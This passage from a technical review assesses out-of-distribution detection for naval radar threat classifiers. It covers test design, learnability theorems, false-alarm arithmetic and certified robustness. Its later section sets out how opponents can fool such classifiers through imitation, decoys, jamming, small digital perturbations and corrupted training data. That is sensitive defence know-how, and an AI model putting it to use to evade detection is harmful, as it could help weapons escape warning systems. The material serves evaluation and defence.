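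Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, developed the method further and tested it on real sea clutter. Each radar sample has a strength and a phase, which is the position of the returning wave within its cycle. Their network is complex-valued, so it processes both together and keeps the information about motion that the phase contains. The clutter came from two recordings made off South Africa. The target echoes were mathematical models, so the researchers could control their strength exactly, but the tests included no echoes from real aircraft or missiles.

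Targets with almost no speed towards or away from the radar were the hardest to detect, because their echoes fall among the strongest echoes from the waves. For these, the autoencoder working on the raw recordings did worse than the best classical detector. It improved when the researchers first used the neighbouring stretches of sea to even out the clutter, and they then combined its output with that of the classical detector. The combination could find targets about 1 to 2 decibels weaker than the classical detector alone could on one recording, and about 0.5 to 1 decibel weaker on the other. If noise were the only limit on range, a gain of 2 decibels would let the radar detect the same target about 12% farther away. At most other speeds, the autoencoder alone did better than the classical methods.

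A fast missile can still appear to be moving at one of the difficult speeds. The recording radar transmitted at 6.9 GHz and sent 5,000 pulses a second, so it could not distinguish between speeds that differ by a multiple of about 109 metres per second. A missile approaching at 326 metres per second, three times that interval, would appear at the same place in the spectrum as a stationary object.

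The 1% false-alarm rate is also far too high for detections to be shown directly to a crew. The combined detector makes a separate decision for each of 16 speed bins in each of 96 range steps of 15 metres, or 1,536 decisions for 1.4 km of sea in one direction. At 1%, about 15 of them would be false alarms each time. Later processing would remove many of these, since false alarms rarely form a steady track.

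The greater limitation for detecting new weapons is that the detector treats everything except clutter as unknown, so it should flag a familiar airliner, a friendly helicopter and a new missile alike. It could help a ship notice a small drone that the radar would otherwise miss among the waves, but its results don't show whether a detector can tell a new missile from the types already in the training data.

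### How one held-out class can flatter a detector

Suppose a detector would catch half of all new weapon types and miss the other half completely. An engineer who tests it on one held-out type, chosen at random, has an even chance of getting a perfect result. Recording more signatures of that type does not help, because 300 images of the same truck still test only one unknown type. With five held-out types, the detector would catch all five only about 3% of the time. Even a detector that caught ten out of ten could, at 95% confidence, miss as many as 26% of new types. This calculation assumes that future weapons resemble a random draw from the held-out ones, but an opponent has a strong incentive to build something different.

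The held-out class may also differ from the known ones for reasons unrelated to its type. Suppose ordinary contacts have strangeness scores that average 0, a new type averages 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. If the engineers recorded the new type in rougher weather, and this raised its scores by 1.5, the AUROC would rise to 0.99, but the increase would be due to the weather. Small datasets are especially prone to this problem because each type often comes from a single trial, with its own date, place and radar settings.

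Repeated use of the held-out class can also inflate a detector's score. Engineers who try 20 combinations of method and setting, and keep the one that best detects the held-out missile, have in effect used that missile for training. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax on a sample of unknown images, and Bauw and colleagues used unknown types to decide when to stop training. Both choices are acceptable in a comparison of methods, but the detectors would probably score lower on a type that nobody had used to tune them.

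### What a naval test should hold out

Besides holding out a target type, a naval test should split the recordings by whatever will change between the training data and the next deployment. It should also keep all recordings of the same flight on the same side of the split.

| What to hold out | What the test measures | How the training data can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole threat family, with all its variants | Detection of a new weapon | An older missile with the same airframe remains in training |
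| A sea area | False alarms on familiar contacts near a new coast | Ships recorded the same airliners on the same routes just outside the area |
| A radar | Dependence on one radar's receiver and settings | Engineers set the threshold with recordings from the held-out radar |
| A season | Sensitivity to weather, atmosphere and migrating birds | Recordings from the same week appear on both sides of the split |

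Holding out a threat family is the hardest of these for a navy to accept, because it has few examples of hostile weapons and wants them all in the training data. It can train one version of the detector without the family, test it, and then train the final version on everything, although the test result strictly applies only to the first version. Engineers can repeat this for each family and look at the worst result as well as the average. In Lee and Kim's experiment, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.69 over the five held-out families, but two of the five results were below 0.5.

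A separate test, using only familiar types, should measure the effect of changing conditions. In the example above, a threshold of about 1.6 flags 5% of ordinary contacts. If a rough season raises every score by 1.5, for ordinary and new types alike, the AUROC remains 0.92 because the order of the scores does not change, but the detector now flags 44% of ordinary contacts. The AUROC alone would not show this increase in false alarms. A naval test should therefore fix the threshold beforehand, as a ship would have to, and report false alarms and misses separately for each sea area and season.

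A new weapon may also first appear off an unfamiliar coast in bad weather. The test should include such combinations, because a detector that handles each change alone may still fail when they occur together. Real recordings of these cases will be very rare, so engineers could follow Rouzoumka and colleagues and add modelled echoes to real clutter, provided that they also add modelled echoes of familiar aircraft to check that the detector isn't reacting to the modelling itself. Preferably, someone independent of the developers should run the test and keep the held-out recordings secret until the detector and its threshold are final.

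### Method rankings and scores at sea

In radar experiments on simulated micro-Doppler data, neural networks outperformed older statistical methods, in most cases by more than the variation between runs, though the best statistical method came within five percentage points of them. Adding a few labelled anomalies helped more than switching between neural methods. Methods that combined a learned detector with a classical one did well in real sea clutter after the researchers had evened out the clutter.

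Rankings of methods with similar scores are unreliable. The three best neural methods in the first micro-Doppler tests scored within 1.4 points of one another, but each varied by 5 to 10 points between runs. Rainey and colleagues used the same detector with four networks that differed only in their random starting values, and it flagged 48% of the clean simulated images with one network and 92% with another. A navy that retrains its classifier with every software update could see the share of contacts flagged change by that much from retraining alone.

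None of these scores can be used to estimate a classifier's performance on a ship, including the number of false alarms in a day's watch or the chance of flagging a particular new missile, because each score depends on the ordinary and unknown inputs that the researchers chose. The ordinary inputs were simulated helicopters, ten ground vehicles or two stretches of sea, whereas a warship would encounter airliners, birds, friendly aircraft and decoys through several radar modes. The researchers also had hundreds or thousands of unknown inputs and knew which inputs were unknown.

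A navy could measure false alarms directly by running the detector on a ship for several months without showing its flags to the crew. Analysts ashore would count the flags on contacts they could later confirm as ordinary. The rate would hold for those waters, that season and that version of the software. The trial would give almost no information about misses, because a ship on an ordinary patrol is unlikely to meet a new weapon, and people might not notice if the detector accepted one as familiar.

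## Mathematical limits and the arithmetic of rare threats

A navy cannot test a detector on weapons it has never seen, so it would benefit from a proof that a detector trained only on known contacts will also catch unknown ones. Statisticians have proofs of this kind for ordinary classification. If the contacts met in use come from the same distribution as the training data, whatever that distribution is, and the classifier's design is not too flexible, the classifier's error approaches the lowest that the design allows as the training data grow. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no similar guarantee holds in general for OOD detection.

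### The learning problem

In their setting, an algorithm receives labelled examples of known types and chooses one decision rule from a fixed set. The rule gives each new contact either a known label or the label "unknown". In use, a share α of the contacts belongs to unknown types. The algorithm has no examples of these and no information about α. Its error is

error = (1 − α) × error on known contacts + α × error on unknown contacts

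Detection is "learnable" if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any rule in the set could achieve. The same rate of convergence must hold for every combination of known and unknown types under consideration.

A proof that detection is not learnable therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every unknown type, but a detector could still work well on many of them. However much known data an algorithm receives, its error will be well above the lowest achievable for some combination of types.

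### Types that overlap

Suppose known drones fly at 40 to 80 metres per second and a new kind flies at 60 to 100, with every speed in each range equally common. A detector flags any drone above a threshold speed. With the threshold at 80 it misses half of the new drones, and with the threshold at 60 it flags half of the known ones. At 70 it misses a quarter of the new drones and flags a quarter of the known ones. The two error rates add up to 50% at any threshold from 60 to 80. A more complicated rule would do no better, because speeds between 60 and 80 are equally common in both kinds.

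The best threshold depends on how common the new drones are. If they make up 10% of contacts, a threshold of 80 gives the lowest error, 5%. If they make up 90%, the same threshold gives an error of 45%, while a threshold of 60 would give 5%. An algorithm trained only on known drones has to set the threshold without data on the proportion of new drones, and more examples of known drones do not supply it.

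Fang and colleagues express the problem as a "linear condition", which must hold if detection is to be learnable:

lowest error at share α = (1 − α) × lowest error on known contacts + α × lowest error on unknown contacts

In the drone example, a rule that flags nothing makes no errors on known drones, and a rule that flags everything makes none on new ones. Both terms on the right are therefore zero, so the condition requires a rule with no errors. But when half of the drones are new, the lowest achievable error is 25%. Overlap breaks the condition whenever the set of rules contains one that is perfect on known contacts and another that is perfect on unknown ones. For a neural-network detector with a single known type, any overlap breaks the condition. Fang and colleagues conjecture that when there are several known types that also overlap one another, detection may be learnable in special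 cases.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, even though the AUROC does not depend on α or on a threshold. Suppose the next new drone may fly either at 20 to 60 metres per second or at 60 to 100. A detector can rank speeds outside the known range as strangest and, within the range, rank slower drones as stranger than faster ones. Its AUROC is then 0.875 against the slow new drone but only 0.625 against the fast one. Reversing the order within the range swaps the two scores, and treating both ends of the range alike gives 0.75 for each. No ranking reaches 0.875 for both, and the known drones give no indication of which new drone will appear.

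### Types that do not overlap

In ordinary classification, a set of rules is learnable if it has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points its rules can divide in every possible way. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, detectors with a finite VC dimension cannot learn to detect every unknown type, even when no unknown type overlaps a known one.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a weaker guarantee. A "uniform" guarantee fixes in advance how many examples are enough. Under a "non-uniform" one, the algorithm eventually reaches its target, but the number of examples it needs can vary by type and has no upper limit. The paper also allows the algorithm to use any rule. Even so, the non-uniform guarantee is impossible if the only assumption is that the types do not overlap,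 because any finite set of training contacts is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between known and unknown. An algorithm that accepts contacts falling in the gaps between its examples may accept a new weapon, while one that flags them may flag most ordinary contacts.

They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all such types. An algorithm that never flags anything has an error of α. If 1 contact in 10,000 is a new threat, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 99.99% of α. This measure counts a missed missile and a false alarm as equally bad, which a navy would not, but the result shows how little can be guaranteed without assumptions about the unknown types.

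With further assumptions, guarantees become possible. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for types that do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of a given width separates known from unknown | Possible | Possible if the known region has a given maximum size |
| The density of the known or the unknown contacts changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the known region has a given maximum size |
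| The known region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Impossible with two or more measurements | Impossible with two or more measurements |
| The known region is convex and known contacts are spread continuously over it | Possible | Impossible with two or more measurements |

Suppose engineers know that every new weapon's speed differs by more than 10 metres per second from that of every known contact. The algorithm for the second row can then accept any speed within 10 metres per second of a training example, and it will never miss a new weapon. With examples at 200, 215 and 230, it accepts speeds from 190 to 240. A known aircraft at 245 causes a false alarm until the training data include a closer example. If all known speeds lie between 200 and 250, one example in each of five 10-metre-per-second intervals is enough. But ten measurements with five intervals each give nearly ten million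 combinations, so even a uniform guarantee may require more data than any navy has.

Gradual change in density helps for a similar reason. If the density of a new type is zero wherever known contacts occur and can rise only slowly, few new contacts lie just outside the known region, so a detector can accept contacts within a small margin of its examples. Convexity is less plausible at sea. If the known contacts include missiles flying at 300 metres per second just above the water and airliners flying at 250 metres per second at an altitude of 10,000 metres, a convex region must also include a contact flying at 275 metres per second at 5,000 metres, which might be a new weapon.

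Some of Fang and colleagues' positive results require a finite number of possible inputs. Digital sensors technically meet this requirement, but a range profile with 33 slices and 256 levels per slice has about 3 × 10⁷⁹ possible values. Another result is closer to engineering practice because it covers cases with a limited number of known distributions and bounded measurements. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable in these cases exactly when a single rule can be nearly the best possible on both the known contacts and every unknown type under consideration. If such a rule exists, quadrupling the training data roughly halves the gap between the detector's error and the lowest possible error.

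Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. That fits the experiments on radar images of vehicles, where results depended heavily on which vehicles were unknown. But nobody can check in advance whether an opponent's next missile will leave the required gap. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible, since some near-OOD types may overlap the known ones.

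### Uncertainty and distance as substitutes

The learnability theorems concern the worst case. Li and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Most detectors measure how far a contact's features are from the training data, or how uncertain the classifier is among its known labels, when they should estimate the probability that the contact comes from outside the training distribution. Training also does not reward a classifier for learning the differences that would reveal a new type.

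In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to separate photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles using only features that dogs share, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it gave real trucks.

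The failures also occurred in larger networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, against three sets of unfamiliar images. The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it missed about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. On images of striped textures, several uncertainty scores did no better than chance. The networks were rightly uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct, but this uncertainty caused familiar photographs to be flagged as unfamiliar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

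Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lay in the features themselves by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. More than 5% error remained on the hardest set, even with features from the largest network, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet. They call this error irreducible, although a classifier with a curved boundary might have reduced it.

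A second source of error was easier to remove, but only with knowledge of the unfamiliar images. Keeping only the feature directions that best revealed a particular unfamiliar set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. By analogy, engineers who tune a detector's features on new drones could make it worse at detecting new missiles.

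More data can even weaken disagreement between members of an ensemble, which is one of the signals. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement disappears as data on known types accumulate, although new types remain just as possible. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. They modelled uncertainty only in the network's last layer, so whole networks trained separately might still disagree.

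An imperfect substitute can still be useful, and Li and colleagues' own results support this. An FPR95 of 66.5% means that the detector flagged 33.5% of the unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught only 5% of the unfamiliar ones. They also concede that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. The gain was especially large when the pre-training data included the kinds of image later used as unfamiliar, but a navy would not have such data for a truly new weapon. A crew may also want to know that a familiar contact is ambiguous, even though the test counts that flag as a false alarm.

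The reply justifies using these scores as an additional warning, but not treating an unflagged contact as familiar, because the score doesn't show when it has failed. The detector scored the dogs that the network classified as cats as ordinary inputs.

### Why likelihood can mislead

Density models seem to avoid this objection, since they estimate how probable a contact's measurements are among ordinary contacts. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that a contact is unfamiliar also depends on how probable its measurements are among unfamiliar contacts. What counts is the ratio

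density among unfamiliar contacts ÷ density among ordinary contacts

and a model trained on ordinary data supplies only the lower half.

Suppose a signature consists of 100 independent numbers that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary contacts and 0.1 for a new weapon with an unusually smooth echo. The weapon's numbers all lie near 0, where the density of ordinary contacts is highest. The logarithm of that density averages about −142 for ordinary contacts and −92 for the weapon. A perfect model of the ordinary data therefore assigns a typical new weapon a density more than 10²¹ times that of a typical ordinary contact. Yet the two are easy to tell apart, because the square root of the sum of the squared numbers is about 10 for ordinary contacts and about 1 for the weapon.

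One remedy is to flag contacts that are atypical in either direction, including those with a suspiciously high density. This would catch the weapon, but Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on which property someone chooses to check. The size of the weapon's numbers is highly atypical, but their average is close to 0, as it is for ordinary contacts, so a test of the average would miss it.

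Real models can fail as badly. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately rebuilt images of textures it had never seen, so its reconstruction error gave little warning that they were unfamiliar, although it detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well. Models that fitted their training pictures of faces more closely were not consistently better at detecting other images. Earlier research on related models found that such failures arose because the models relied too much on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unfamiliar images may share, and too little on the content of the image.

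Li and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example in which a worse model of the ordinary data makes a better detector. Ordinary values average 0 and unfamiliar ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector using a correct model of the ordinary values flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. One using a wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only high values and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar values happen to be high, and its AUROC would fall to 0.08 if they averaged −2. The example therefore gives a navy no reason to prefer inaccurate models.

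Even a perfectly estimated density depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the strength of ordinary echoes is spread evenly between 0 and 30 decibels, so that the weakest and strongest echoes have the same density. Decibels are logarithmic, so the same echoes run from 1 to 1,000 in plain units of power, and the last few decibels cover most of that range. The density per unit of power is therefore 1,000 times lower for the strongest echo than for the weakest. A detector that flags low densities would flag strong echoes first if it used power, but would treat all these echoes alike if it used decibels. The ratio between two distributions' densities at the same echo strength would be the same on either scale, because the change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor.

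Engineers therefore have to choose a representation that keeps the differences they care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, a model of individual breeds assigns each dog a probability about 100 times lower than each cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. A model with only two categories, "cat" and "dog", would work better for that.

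Jaziri and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues, proved that if different inputs can receive the same score, then some unfamiliar distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. This holds whichever model computes the score. Suppose a detector measures only how far a contact's speed lies from 250 metres per second, and ordinary contacts fly faster or slower than that equally often. A new type that always flies faster, but differs from 250 metres per second by the same distribution of amounts, gets the same distribution of scores, so a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary contacts also flags 5% of the new type. Using several scores makes such matches rarer, but they remain possible as long as different inputs can produce the same set of scores.

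### False alarms when threats are rare

How useful a flag is depends on how rare novel threats are, as well as on the detector. Suppose a ship meets 10,000 ordinary contacts and one novel threat in a day, and its detector catches 95% of novel threats. These figures are illustrative, since no navy has published real ones.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
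| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% |

In the first row, the detector flags 500 ordinary contacts and, on average, 0.95 threats, so only about 0.19% of its flags (0.95 ÷ 500.95) are right. Catching every threat instead of 95% of them would hardly change that percentage. A false alarm would occur about every three minutes. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the share of contacts that are novel threats.

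The table also overstates performance, because it holds detection at 95% while false alarms fall. With a real detector, a stricter threshold reduces detections as well as false alarms. If scores for ordinary and novel contacts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of novel contacts at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 58% at 0.1%. The best detector in Bauw and colleagues' micro-Doppler tests had an AUROC of 0.95. Under the same assumption, it would catch about 22% of novel contacts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and about 2% of its flags would be correct.

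In wartime, when novel threats are more common, a larger share of flags is correct. With 100 novel threats among 10,000 ordinary contacts, and a detector that still catches 95% of the threats, 16% of flags are correct at a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% at a 0.1% rate. A crew that had learned in peacetime to dismiss the flags would then be wrong to do so.

Even a flag that is right only 0.2% of the time is informative, because a novel threat is 19 times as likely after the flag as before it. That could justify a minor automatic response, such as a longer radar look. If a second test had the same error rates and made its errors independently, counting only the contacts that both tests flagged would leave 25 false alarms a day, and 3.5% of the remaining flags would be right. As with repeated radar looks, though, the errors are unlikely to be independent.

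### What a clean test can prove

A false-alarm rate is fairly easy to check because ordinary contacts are plentiful. About 3,000 independent ordinary contacts without a false alarm show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. The same calculation applies to misses, but suitable test targets are much harder to obtain.

Suppose a detector catches the target in all 30 trials of a test. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of 30 successes would be (1 − m)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only miss rates above 9.5%. The table shows how many trials without a miss would support stronger claims.

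| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| Miss rate no higher than 10% | 29 |
| Miss rate no higher than 5% | 59 |
| Miss rate no higher than 1% | 299 |
| Miss rate no higher than 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss in 30 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 9.5% to about 15%. Supporting the 95% detection rate in the false-alarm example would take 59 trials without a miss. Combat provides too few cases for this. Even if all 16 drones and missiles that USS Spruance shot down had been new types and a detector had flagged every one, the detector's miss rate could still have been as high as 17%.

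The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and, as with held-out classes, that future threats resemble the test targets. Running more trials does not give a confidence limit for weapons unlike any of those targets.

### Limits that a navy could change

Some of these limits are theorems, while others depend on choices about sensors, training and testing.

| Limit | Basis | What a navy could change |
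|---|---|---|
| No detector can be guaranteed to work for all unknown types | Theorem | The range of unknown types it designs for |
| Overlapping types cannot be fully separated | Theorem for a given set of measurements | The measurements |
| Density depends on the units and representation | Theorem | The representation |
| A classifier's features may omit the differences that reveal a new type | Experiments on images and text | The variety of the training data |
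| Most flags are false | Arithmetic with assumed rates | The false-alarm rate and which contacts the detector examines |
| Thirty clean trials allow a 9.5% miss rate | Arithmetic that assumes independent trials | The number and variety of trials |

Better sensors could remove some overlaps. If the known drones in the speed example had cool electric motors and the new ones had hot piston engines, an infrared sensor could distinguish them even though speed could not. A detector that accepted only temperatures close to those of known drones would catch the new ones without having seen any, as in Garov and Chaudhuri's case with a gap. A later drone with a cool electric motor would restore the overlap.

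The ship could also reduce false alarms by excluding contacts it has already identified by other means. If transponder replies, flight plans and radar heights all agreed for 9,000 of the 10,000 ordinary contacts, the detector would need to examine only the other 1,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would then raise one false alarm a day instead of ten, and about half of its flags would be right. That improvement depends on the detector still examining the novel threat.

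## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Suppose an opponent could build 20 different new weapons, and a ship's detector would flag 19 of them. If the opponent picked one at random, the detector would miss it 5% of the time. An opponent who knows which design the detector misses can build only that one, which raises the miss rate to 100% even though the detector still flags 95% of the 20 designs. Even an opponent without this knowledge may choose a design that the detector misses. A weapon that resembles a harmless aircraft is attractive because it may deceive a human crew, and the same resemblance can make a detector accept it.

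Reporting a detector's worst result over all conceivable inputs would not help. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) points out that such a worst-case AUROC would be close to zero if the detector confidently accepted even one unfamiliar input. Researchers therefore limit what the adversary may change, and their results hold only within that limit.

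Opponents can interfere with a classifier in several ways. Imitation makes a threat resemble a type that the classifier considers harmless. If the imitation were perfect, the measurements would be equally likely from either type, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a threat would stay at its base rate. A decoy is a harmless object that resembles a threat, so it causes the opposite error. Jamming adds radio energy that hides or distorts the echo, so it is a deliberate form of covariate shift. Digital perturbation changes the numbers that enter the classifier, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. Corrupted training data gives the classifier false or misleading examples to learn from before it goes to sea.

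### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common kind of network becomes more certain as some inputs become more extreme. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the measurements.

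Multiplying all of a contact's measurements by a growing factor s eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the one with the highest rate eventually leads the others by a growing margin. Suppose the missile logit is 2s + 1 and the airliner logit is s + 3. The two are equal when s is 2. The network gives "missile" a probability of 99.3% when s is 7 and 99.995% when s is 12, although there is no training data at either point.

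The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two logits depend on the measurements in exactly the same way. It also assumes that measurements can grow without limit, which is less realistic because pixels have a maximum brightness and radar receivers have a maximum output. Software that scales every signature to a standard strength would undo the multiplication. Hein and colleagues tested the effect of a limit by scaling up random noise and clipping it to the permitted brightness range. Ordinary networks trained on four image collections still gave at least 98.7% of these inputs a confidence above 95%.

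A rule that rejects low-confidence contacts cannot catch such inputs. If the logits are divided by a constant, as in ODIN, the adversary just needs a larger factor. But the theorem applies only to the classifier's outputs, so a separate model of the ordinary data could still flag these inputs.

Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy, ACET, which trains the network to have low confidence on noise images and on the most misleading images close to them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against deliberately altered noise from 0.035 to 0.999 without reducing ordinary accuracy. Against photographs of similar but unknown objects, the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852.

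A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), changes the network itself by adding an extra class that provably outweighs the original ones far from the training data. This addresses the problem the theorem identified, but an opponent has more reason to build something that resembles a familiar aircraft than something that produces such extreme inputs.

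### Why rejecting is nearly as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to detect that an input has been tampered with than to classify it correctly. The theorem concerns a known type whose measurements an opponent can change by up to some distance. A robust detector must label the original input correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either give the correct label or reject the input.

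Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes half as large. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector, and use its label if it accepts the input.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within half the distance for an input that the detector accepts, and use that label.

Suppose a contact's true measurement is 100, and the detector is robust to changes of up to 10. An opponent shifts the measurement to 104, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 99 to 109 for an input the detector accepts. It will find one, because the range includes the original value of 100. The label of any accepted input will be correct, because the whole range is within 10 of the original. Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 5 can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of up to 10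 by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within 5.

A rejection option can therefore double the size of the changes that a system withstands, but it does not avoid the difficulty of building a robust classifier. The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real network with many measurements, so the proof is mainly useful for checking claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One claim was 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 units. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 units, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

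Such a slow classifier could conceivably exist even if no fast one does. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computing alone, and that a shortage of data seems to be the greater obstacle. Weak testing more likely explains the detectors' reported robustness, since most of the 14 evaluations used attacks that did not adapt to the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. A certified detector achieved 37% accuracy against changes twice as large as those for which a certified classifier achieved 39%.

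The theorem does not apply to a wholly new missile, which is not an altered version of anything in the training data. It also requires a proper measure of distance. Tramèr notes that there is no such measure for changes confined to one patch of an image, and the same may be true of a change to one part of an aircraft.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can push a particular score past a particular value. Testing can only show that the attacks someone tried have failed. Meinke and colleagues' method, ProoD, provides certificates for unfamiliar images by combining an ordinary classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. With K known types, the final probability of each type is

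p(type) = p(familiar) × classifier's probability + [1 − p(familiar)] ÷ K

If the second network gives a low probability that the input is familiar, the result is close to 1/K for each of the K types, however confident the classifier is. With four types and a proof that p(familiar) cannot exceed 0.2, no type can receive a probability above 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4, or 40%.

Interval bound propagation provides the proof by tracking the highest and lowest possible values through the network layer by layer. If a unit calculates 2x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this for every unit gives a guaranteed upper limit on p(familiar).

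The certificates cover changes of up to 1% of the brightness range in every pixel of an unfamiliar image. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. GOOD is an earlier certified method from the same group.

| Method | Accuracy on known types | AUROC without changes | AUROC under the attacks tried | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
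| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.94 | 0.00 | None |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.97 | 0.00 | None |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.99 | 0.05 | None |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

ProoD's certificates barely reduce ordinary accuracy (from 95.01% to 94.99%), whereas GOOD's reduce it by more than seven percentage points. But a guarantee of 0.53 is barely better than chance. When the known images came from a hundred classes instead of ten, ProoD's guarantees were between 0.09 and 0.23. In a test with nine types of animal as the known classes and photographs of aircraft as the unfamiliar inputs, the guarantee was 0.67.

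A ship needs a fixed threshold, but Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful guarantee on the share of altered unfamiliar inputs that such a threshold would accept. Their method, ProoD, also needs example outliers for training, and its certificates don't cover altered versions of known types. Neither these certificates nor Tramèr's theorem covers an opponent who designs a different object instead of slightly changing a given one.

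Other methods also produce certificates, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading ones for classifiers. Lipschitz methods limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If "missile" leads by 3 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, the label cannot change within 1.5 units. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the combined answers. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), this takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If one pass took a millisecond, 10,000 passes in sequence would take ten seconds, a long time for a crew with little more than a minute.

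For larger changes, of about 3% of the brightness range, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) found that certified detectors could not yet match networks trained on attacked images. But tests may overestimate the robustness of these networks. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) explains that a network's response can be so flat around unfamiliar images that an attack has no slope to follow and fails, which makes a weak detector appear robust.

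### Robustness tests in 2026

Recent detectors still fail under attack, though some fail less badly. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested common scores on CIFAR-10 and proposed a defence called ROSS. ROSS adds random noise to an input 25 times, calculates the strangeness score each time, and takes the median. It also measures how much the scores vary, because they tend to vary more for unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the AUROC after an attack altered unfamiliar images to look familiar.

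| Score | Changes up to 0.8% of the brightness range | Up to 1.6% | Up to 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Distance to the boundary between types | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| The same distance with ROSS | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means the correct ranking was almost completely reversed. ROSS prevented this reversal, but at the largest change its four versions still had an FPR95 between 82% and 94%, compared with 95% for random flagging. The attack in these tests targeted only the underlying score, so an attack designed for the complete ROSS score might do better.

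Stoica and colleagues also tested the reverse attack, which makes ordinary images look unfamiliar. At sea this would produce false alarms and could lead a crew to ignore the detector. Some earlier defences resisted one kind of attack better than the other, while ROSS performed about equally against both.

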